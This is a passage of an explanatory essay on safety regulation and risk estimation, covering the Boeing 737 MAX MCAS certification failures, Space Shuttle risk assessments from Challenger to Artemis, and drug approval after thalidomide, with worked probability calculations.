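The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but had received the information in fragments that went to separate groups. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds, and the documents it submitted did not make clear which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA and Boeing settled open questions about the aircraft in 88 "issue papers", none of them specifically about MCAS. The reviewers thought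 that a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the programme's leaders approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. Boeing never told the FAA about the ten-second test, and no rule required it to.

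### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings, which led MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the stabiliser. The plane landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that the crew had used the switches.

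The next day the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after the aircraft took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

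The Ethiopian crew did cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They then had to move it by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser has already moved. They could not turn the wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the MAX training course did not specifically teach pilots about these forces.

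Lion Air's maintenance had real faults, and some commentators blamed the airlines, but both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The crew of the Denpasar flight recovered from the failure, but they needed a third person to work out what was happening.

### An estimate of fifteen more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the MAX flight manual. Neither this order nor the bulletin Boeing had issued the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information.

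FAA staff then estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's expected life of 30 to 45 years, or one every two or three years. The estimate assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would handle the failure correctly. It became public only at a House hearing in December 2019.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it regarded the new instructions as enough protection until Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to take months. Spreading the risk over decades made those months look safe. Suppose that 5,000 aircraft each fly for 30 years, which makes 150,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes would then be one per 10,000 aircraft-years. With about 350 aircraft in service, the expected number of crashes in the next six months would be

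350 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.02

or a 2% chance of one crash. But the MAX had already crashed once, when the whole fleet had flown for a few hundred aircraft-years at most. If the estimated rate had been right, there was only a small chance of a crash that early. One accident is thin evidence of a rate, but it was a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, and the assumption about the crews was the obvious thing to doubt.

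The second crash came less than five months after the first. Other regulators, including those of China, the European Union and Canada, grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. In a preliminary review published in August 2020, the FAA listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the aircraft's safety issues. It allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once per event.

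### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work on the MAX. US law has allowed the FAA to delegate safety findings to qualified private individuals since long before the MAX. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that held this authority. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

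The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91. It had meant to keep approval of the safety assessments that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected another that needed corrections and, in the same decision, let Boeing approve the corrected version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

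The best defence of delegation is that regulators lack the staff and expertise to do without it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The engineers building a new flight-control system usually know it best, and a regulator would have to compete with manufacturers to hire enough of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that delegation is common among regulators worldwide and that its extent does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is adequately involved. Regulators have also used delegation in certifying airliners with excellent safety records.

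The history of MCAS partly supports this defence. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer with delegated authority asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The same engineer raised a concern about repeated activation in June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against him. An FAA office with two technical staff per programme might never have thought of either problem. But colleagues dismissed the concerns, and nobody passed them to the FAA because no rule required it. Boeing's procedures told delegated engineers to try to resolve problems inside the unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical points, and had to submit a summary of the conversation afterwards. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers.

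The House Transportation Committee went further and described the FAA as a captured regulator. One of its examples concerns the 787, on which Boeing had stopped fitting some copper foil that protects the wing's fuel tanks from lightning. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, after Boeing appealed. Hiring more engineers would not have helped in this case, because the FAA's own specialists had already objected. The committee's report was written by one party's staff, but much of it relies on Boeing's and the FAA's own records.

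Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. This may well be largely true, and the committee treated it as the strongest evidence that the rules were inadequate.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees' work. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the findings. If this last rule had applied in 2016, the FAA would have had to check the four-second assumption.

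The law did little about failures in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit, called a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets, had kept no record of doing so, and had closed it without its four bolts. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's supervision.

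Boeing has since kept most of its delegated authority over designs, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA has been stricter about the final check on each finished aircraft, which it took over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of the airworthiness certificates for these aircraft again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors.

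### Wrong requirements or broken software

Bloomfield and Rushby call the MCAS crashes a typical but egregious example of their claim that modern aircraft fail because the requirements are wrong, while the software does what its specification says. They seem to be right about the chain of events that brought down the two aircraft. Boeing's engineers specified one sensor, repeated activation and a limit of 2.5 degrees, and the software implemented all of this correctly. When an engineer asked in June 2016 about false sensor readings, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. Testing against the requirements could not have exposed the mistake unless they had included that shutdown.

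The original error was in Boeing's hazard analysis, which had not properly considered what would happen if a sensor failed. MCAS did break two of Boeing's written requirements, that it have no "objectionable interaction" with the pilot's flying and that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. That looks like a failure of verification, as Bloomfield and Rushby define it. But MCAS probably met both requirements when its sensor readings were correct, and broke them when a sensor failed.

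The alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing had certified it as a standard feature, but the software did not meet its specification because it tied the alert to an optional display that many airlines did not buy. Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew about the fault. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, since it could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after the Denpasar flight. The claim that no modern accident has come from a failure of verification is therefore true of the main cause of the Lion Air crash, but not of every contributing factor.

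The door plug failure does not fit the claim either. Boeing's requirements for the plug were sound and included the four bolts, but its factory delivered an aircraft without them.

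## The Space Shuttle: judging the odds of disaster from past successes

Boeing and the FAA could draw on decades of flights by earlier 737s. NASA, the US space agency, had no such record when it first launched the Space Shuttle in April 1981 with two astronauts on board. The Shuttle took off using two solid-fuel boosters and three main engines fed from a large external tank, and it landed like a glider. NASA never had more than four in service and kept altering them. The fleet flew 135 missions in 30 years, about as many flights as airlines now make in two minutes. Challenger was destroyed in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, and all seven people on board each one died.

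### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

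The higher figures had some basis in records. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because this count included early failures of new designs, Feynman considered 1 in 50 a reasonable rate for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster would mean losing about one flight in 50.

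Feynman found no comparable calculation behind the managers' figure. NASA officials argued that Ullian's data came from unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." But the engineers judged the risk of failure to be a thousand times higher than the managers did.

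Estimates for the main engines varied almost as much. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, NASA managers at 1 in 100,000 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman worked from the running time. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, that gives

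500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

He had to add the problems that engineers already knew about and had not solved.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Managers had treated the 24 safe flights before it as evidence of safety, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a run that short proves very little. The highest failure rate that 24 successes leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is

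1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

or about 12% per flight. The record could not settle the dispute between engineers and managers either. If the true rate was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. One loss was far more informative. At the engineers' rate, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22%, but at the managers' rate it was about 1 in 4,000.

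Counting flights only as successes or failures also discards most of the information they provide. The boosters parachuted into the sea after each launch, and engineers who took them apart kept finding damage.

### Erosion and the "safety factor"

Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but gas sometimes eroded them and sometimes blew past them. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including the last ten.

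On a flight in January 1985, gas eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman called this a strange use of the term. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. In his view, the erosion showed that nobody understood the joint, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

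NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the value of the fitted curve and others were half, so real erosion could easily be twice the prediction.

Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in a similar way. Under FAA practice, a crack in a turbine blade counted as a failure, and two sample engines had to run for twice the certified time without cracking. For one set of blades, NASA eventually allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which it had found the first cracks. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

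### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a very cold night in Florida. The boosters' rubber O-rings stiffen in the cold and seal more slowly. In a teleconference that evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch, in January 1985. NASA managers disputed the evidence, pointing out that rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. NASA had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, although a readiness review is supposed to require proof that it is safe.

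The next morning the air was only a few degrees above freezing. A joint in the right booster leaked, flame reached the external tank, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch.

The engineers' case was stronger than it looked that night, because the discussion focused on the flights with damage. The presidential commission later included the flights without damage. It found damage in joints of the type that failed on only three of about twenty flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been well under 1%.

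### How warnings became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In the words of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), "that which was deviant or anomalous incrementally became redefined as normal". At each review, officials saw that the previous flight had returned safely despite damage. They accepted slightly more damage as an allowable risk, and that became the standard for the next review. Vaughan found that they were mostly following NASA's rules, under pressure to keep to a schedule.

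Feynman was less charitable to the managers. He suspected that they either exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figures because they barely communicated with their engineers. He thought the worst consequence of their figures was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to fly, such as the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe, who died on Challenger. If Feynman was right, franker managers would help, but on Vaughan's account, honest people following the same procedures could make the same mistake again.

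Feynman found one group that had kept its standards. A separate team tested the Shuttle's flight software as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as serious. Even so, Orr (2015) reports that NASA later estimated a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would destroy the vehicle during the first flight's ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew.

### Columbia

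Insulating foam often broke off the external tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. The orbiter was not designed to withstand these strikes, but it kept landing safely, and NASA came to regard the damage as something to repair between flights. In the late 1990s, to comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that debris strikes then increased, raising the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%.

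In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the edge of Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole the foam had made, and the orbiter broke apart during re-entry. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the investigators' report that compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents. NASA had replaced managers and reformed its safety office after Challenger, but it repeated the pattern 17 years later, which favours her explanation over Feynman's.

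### Building a risk estimate for a whole vehicle

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of losing a vehicle by listing the ways it could happen and adding up their probabilities. Analysts describe each way as an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Fault trees, like those for airliners, supply the probability that a safeguard fails. Suppose that debris damages the heat shield on one flight in 100, that inspectors miss the damage one time in five, and that missed damage is fatal one time in four. That scenario would contribute

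0.01 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 flights

Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, describe the version that NASA used late in the programme. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others contributed to it. The analysts took failure rates from general industry data and adjusted them to the Shuttle's own record, and used simulator sessions to help estimate crew errors. Their overall figure was one loss in 85 missions, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Five scenarios made up two-thirds of the risk:

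| Scenario | Chance per mission | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny meteoroid or orbital debris hits the orbiter | 1 in 277 | 31% |
| Main engine fails catastrophically | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Launch debris damages the heat shield | 1 in 840 | 10% |
| Crew error during re-entry | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
| Solid rocket motor fails catastrophically | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |

The assessment left out spacewalks, payloads and most work on the ground. More seriously, analysts can add up only the scenarios they have thought of, using the probabilities they believe at the time. A 1998 assessment, which covered only part of the vehicle's risks, put the chance of a loss at 1 in 234, less than five years before Columbia broke up.

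NASA later used its risk model, with everything it had learned, to estimate the risk on earlier flights. The result was 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of an early version of this analysis, which put the risk at the end of the programme at 1 in 90. The actual record was two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 68. If the risk was 1 in 10 at the start, NASA should have expected to lose two or three of the first 25 flights and was fairly lucky to lose one. But NASA knew about both accidents when it built the model, so the model's rough agreement with the record is not independent confirmation.

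By this estimate, the managers were wrong by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of ten. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a detailed assessment just before the Challenger disaster would have put the risk at only a fifth of its true level, mainly because it would have underestimated the danger from the boosters and debris.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps, mostly after the accidents made its causes obvious. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. He was right about the exact number, but anyone could have examined the damaged O-rings, which were enough to rule out odds of 1 in 100,000.

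### Artemis

NASA's Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon has even fewer flights to learn from. For the first two landings, NASA limits the risk of losing the crew to 1 in 40 during operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). These are thresholds the design has to meet, though news reports sometimes present them as estimates. The threshold for a 210-day mission to the International Space Station is 1 in 200.

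Artemis I flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022. *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment* (Wattles, 2026) reports that before the flight, NASA put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. Orion returned, but its heat shield had lost material in 103 places. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) also lists melted separation bolts and 24 faults in power distribution.

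Before Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with a crew, NASA declined to publish an estimate of the risk. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean." *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports his example that NASA's models rank debris in space as the biggest risk, but the trouble on both lost Shuttles began during launch. Two accidents are too few to show that the models are wrong, and without a published figure, outsiders have less to check. Still, the Shuttle's record makes his distrust of a precise number understandable.

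Artemis II flew with nearly the same heat shield. Wattles (2026), in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*, quotes the former astronaut Charlie Camarda, a heat-shield expert, who called the plan "crazy". Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had served on an independent review, called it "a deviant heat shield" but believed that NASA understood the problem. The word "deviant" recalls Vaughan's phrase. But rather than rely on the capsule's safe return in 2022, NASA spent more than a year looking for the cause of the damage, tested the material in hot gas, and shortened the re-entry path to limit the shield's time in the damaging range of temperatures.

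The crew of four launched on 1 April 2026, flew around the Moon and returned safely. NASA counted nine spots of lost material on the shield, compared with 103 on the first flight, which is good evidence that its explanation was right. However, Dobrijevic (2026) reports in *'Cabin leak suspected'* that the crew was warned of a possible cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn.

Artemis has flown a crew only once so far. Its rocket and capsule have flown twice without a loss, which rules out, at 95% confidence, only a loss rate above 78%. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a new launch vehicle typically halves after about 40 flights. At one flight a year, Artemis would take four decades to fly that many.

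NASA plans to test its lunar landers with a crew in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land on the Moon in 2028. SpaceX's lander would need an estimated 10 to 20 refuelling flights, and nobody has attempted refuelling in orbit on that scale. In October 2026 NASA's safety panel urged a review of the mission's design because of the refuelling, according to SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026). The crew would take an elevator to the surface from a cabin about 115 feet up. As of March 2026 they had no other way back in if it failed, and NASA would not be able to rescue them.

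## Drug approval after thalidomide: staged trials and the weighing of benefit

A Shuttle launch put a whole crew at risk at once, but a drug company can try a new medicine on a few people first and stop if they fall ill. It can therefore gather far more evidence before the product goes on sale. The US system of staged trials took its present shape in 1962, after the country narrowly avoided a thalidomide disaster.

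One of Frances Kelsey's first assignments as a medical officer at the FDA was an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The manufacturer repeatedly sent what it regarded as proof of safety, but Kelsey kept asking for more reliable evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The FDA estimates that mothers in 46 countries who had taken it gave birth to more than 10,000 children with deformities. Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States, although the company had given tablets to many American doctors for loosely controlled trials.

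Public alarm over thalidomide helped a pending bill through Congress, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Since 1938, the law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments made them wait for approval and supply substantial evidence that the drug worked. They also gave the FDA control over human trials and the power to set manufacturing standards and inspect factories regularly.

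Requiring proof of effectiveness made sense after thalidomide harmed babies. All drugs have adverse effects, and nobody can judge whether those effects are acceptable without knowing how the drug benefits the patient.

### The path to approval

A company first tests a new compound on cells and animals, usually one rodent species and one non-rodent. It looks for which organs the drug damages and the highest dose that causes no harm, then uses that dose to choose a much smaller one for people. The FDA is trying to replace some of this work with human cells grown on chips and with computer models, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development* (2026).

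The company then sends the results and its plan for a first human trial to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. An ethics committee must also agree. Human trials usually follow in three phases. The table gives the typical number of participants in each phase, with average durations and success rates that the industry association BIO and its research partners calculated for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | People | Main purpose | Average duration | Share that advance |
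|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find safe doses | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs of benefit and choose a dose | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase III | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Test benefit and find commoner harms | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| FDA review | None | Decide on approval | 1.3 years | 90.6% |

Multiplying the success rates gives

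0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

so about one drug in 13 that enters human trials reaches the market, after an average of ten and a half years. All of these drugs had looked promising enough in the laboratory to justify giving them to people. The steepest loss comes in Phase II, which is usually the first real test of whether the drug does patients any good.

After a successful Phase III, the company sends the FDA a dossier with the data on individual patients, the animal studies and a description of how it makes the drug. FDA doctors and statisticians then reanalyse the data themselves. A drug company designs, pays for and runs its trials, but it cannot make the finding that its drug is safe and effective. In aircraft certification, by contrast, Boeing's own staff made many of the findings on the FAA's behalf.

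FDA staff also inspect factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials. The agency approves a drug for a specific use and dose, and settles the wording of the label that tells doctors about these and the known harms. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses, often on weaker evidence.

### Why volunteers no longer take a first dose together

On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave people the first doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells. The developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with it. In its tests, monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The usual method was to divide such a dose by about 3 to allow for the monkeys' smaller size, and by 10 for safety:

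50 ÷ 3.1 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.6 mg per kg

TeGenero chose 0.1 mg per kg, which was 16 times lower still and 500 times below the dose that the monkeys had tolerated.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that six healthy men received the drug between 8 and 9 a.m. and two others received a placebo. Symptoms began within one to two hours of each infusion. Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010) reports that the first volunteer was already ill when staff dosed the sixth. The men's T cells were releasing large amounts of inflammatory signals, a reaction called a cytokine storm. By midnight all six needed intensive care. They survived, some with permanent injuries.

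TeGenero had anticipated this reaction and told the ethics committee that the risk was low. Neither the British regulator's medical assessor nor the committee questioned the plan to dose eight people within two hours. One later explanation of why the monkey tests did not predict the reaction is that the antibody's target differs slightly between humans and monkeys. *Living in LALA land?* describes another, that the two species carry the target on their cells differently.

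*Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) describes the 22 recommendations of a government panel led by the molecular biologist Gordon Duff. One was to give the first dose in high-risk trials to a single person and wait for any reaction before dosing others (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). The Royal Statistical Society asked researchers to justify the length of that wait in advance. A one-day wait would probably have limited the injuries from TGN1412 to one man.

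Staggering doses works best against harms that are common and appear quickly. If a drug injures half the people who take it, the first volunteer will be unharmed half the time. Attarwala also describes the trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that animals had tolerated at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study of 43 patients, lasting two to four weeks, found no liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, a patient's liver failed and the researchers stopped treatment for everyone. Seven patients developed severe liver damage; five died and two survived only with transplants. Starting patients a day or a week apart would not have protected them.

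Regulators have also become more cautious about the starting dose. For unfamiliar drugs like TGN1412, they now look for the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect, as well as the largest dose that did not harm the test animals. In June 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using mathematical models of how a drug acts on the body to choose first doses, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

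### Separating the drug's effect from everything else

A patient may recover because the illness has run its course, or feel better because a doctor has taken an interest. Large trials use several methods to separate such effects from the drug's.

The first is randomisation, in which a computer assigns each patient by chance to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment. This makes the groups roughly similar in age, severity of illness and factors that nobody has thought of, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment.

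Blinding means that neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is getting the drug. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft revision of its guidance, gives an example of how blinding can fail. In a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, a drug's effects may reveal who is taking it, and patients who know they are on the drug may try harder.

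The company must also name its main outcome, the primary endpoint, before it sees any results. By convention, a trial should give a useless drug no more than a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. But if the company measured 20 unrelated outcomes and reported whichever looked best, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose that 10% of patients die on the existing treatment and 8% on the new drug. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with the error limit at 2.5%, the trial needs this many patients in each group:

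(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 4,300

The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 are the bell-curve values for the 2.5% limit and the 90% power. If the drug cut deaths to 5% instead, fewer than 600 patients per group would be enough. Trials therefore tend to be big enough to detect the benefit the company hopes for, but may be much too small to detect a rare harm.

Researchers should stop a long trial early if the drug is clearly saving or killing people, but each look at the results increases the risk that chance will mislead them. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 2.5% limit, a useless drug would pass at least one about 7% of the time. Researchers therefore fix stopping rules in advance. Under one common rule, a trial can stop for benefit at the first of five looks only if a useless drug would produce so strong a result by chance at most about three times in a million.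 The limit loosens at each look and reaches about 2% at the last.

An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians examines these interim results and advises whether to continue the trial. The company and the treating doctors usually do not see the results, because hints of success or failure could change who joins the trial and how doctors treat the patients. Boards generally need weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

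### A harm too rare for the trial

Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and that 3,000 patients take it in trials. The chance that none of them suffers it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

or 74%. If 10 million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will suffer liver failure. If the 3,000 include an equal-sized placebo group, only 1,500 people took the drug, and the chance of seeing no cases rises to 86%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, 30,000 people would have to take it.

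Harms that resemble common illnesses, such as the heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx, are even harder to detect. Requiring trials of 30,000 people for every drug would delay all of them and make many too expensive to develop.

### Why a cancer drug may be more dangerous than a headache pill

Suppose a cancer kills 600 of every 1,000 patients within two years. A new drug kills 20 of the 1,000 through its side effects but prevents 170 other deaths, so 150 more patients survive. Most patients would want it. The same side effects would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Even a pill that killed only one user in 100,000 would cause 100 deaths among 10 million people, whose headaches would mostly have passed anyway and who could have taken a safer pill.

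The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so the same drug can be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. It approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a bone marrow cancer in 2006, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

The FDA can still reject a drug for a fatal disease. In November 2026 it declined to approve ivonescimab for a type of lung cancer. BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* reports that patients who took it with chemotherapy lived for a median of 16.8 months, compared with 14 months on chemotherapy and a placebo. But the trial narrowly missed the survival threshold the company had set in advance, and the FDA treated the company's later survival analyses as exploratory. Ivonescimab delayed tumour growth, but the FDA considered the delay modest given the added toxicity. Of the 275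 patients whose cancer grew or who died, 257 had enrolled in China, so the agency could not tell whether the result applied to Americans.

Some patients might choose the drug anyway, and the FDA has begun to give patients more say in such judgements. Karim Mikhail, who heads its centre for biological products, says companies developing drugs for rare diseases should involve patients from the start, including when defining the balance of benefit and risk, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices*.

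### Whether caution costs lives

A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work or is too dangerous, or reject one that would have helped. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the FDA has good reason to fear the first mistake much more. Newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, needlessly delaying it for a year means 5,000 people die who could have been saved. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also attributes the FDA's caution to fear of criticism.

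In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate the limit that would minimise the expected harm from both kinds of mistake, rather than taking 2.5% as given. They weighted the mistakes with data on the death and disability that each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit was too loose.

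A simplified version shows why the answer varies so much. Take a trial with 90% power at the 2.5% limit. Raising the limit to 25% increases the chance of approving a useless drug by 22.5 percentage points, but cuts the chance of missing a good one from 10% to about 0.5%. If half of all drugs tested work, the looser limit does less harm whenever missing a good drug is worse than approving a useless one by a factor of more than

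(0.25 − 0.025) ÷ (0.10 − 0.005) ≈ 2.4

That is easy to believe for a disease that kills most patients within a year, but it may not be for a slow disease with several decent treatments.

Much depends on how many of the drugs work. If only 100 of every 1,000 do, regulators using the usual limit would approve 90 of those and about 23 useless ones. With the looser limit, they would approve nearly all of the 100 good drugs, along with 225 useless ones, and doctors would have no way of telling them apart.

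The main reply to Tabarrok is that useless drugs still have side effects, cost money and take the place of better treatments. Once they are on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial that might show the drugs don't work. About four in ten drugs that enter Phase III go no further, even though their companies thought they were worth the cost of a large trial. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, calls on the FDA to keep "rigorous and consistent approval standards" for all new products. Kelsey's caution over thalidomide also caused a delay.

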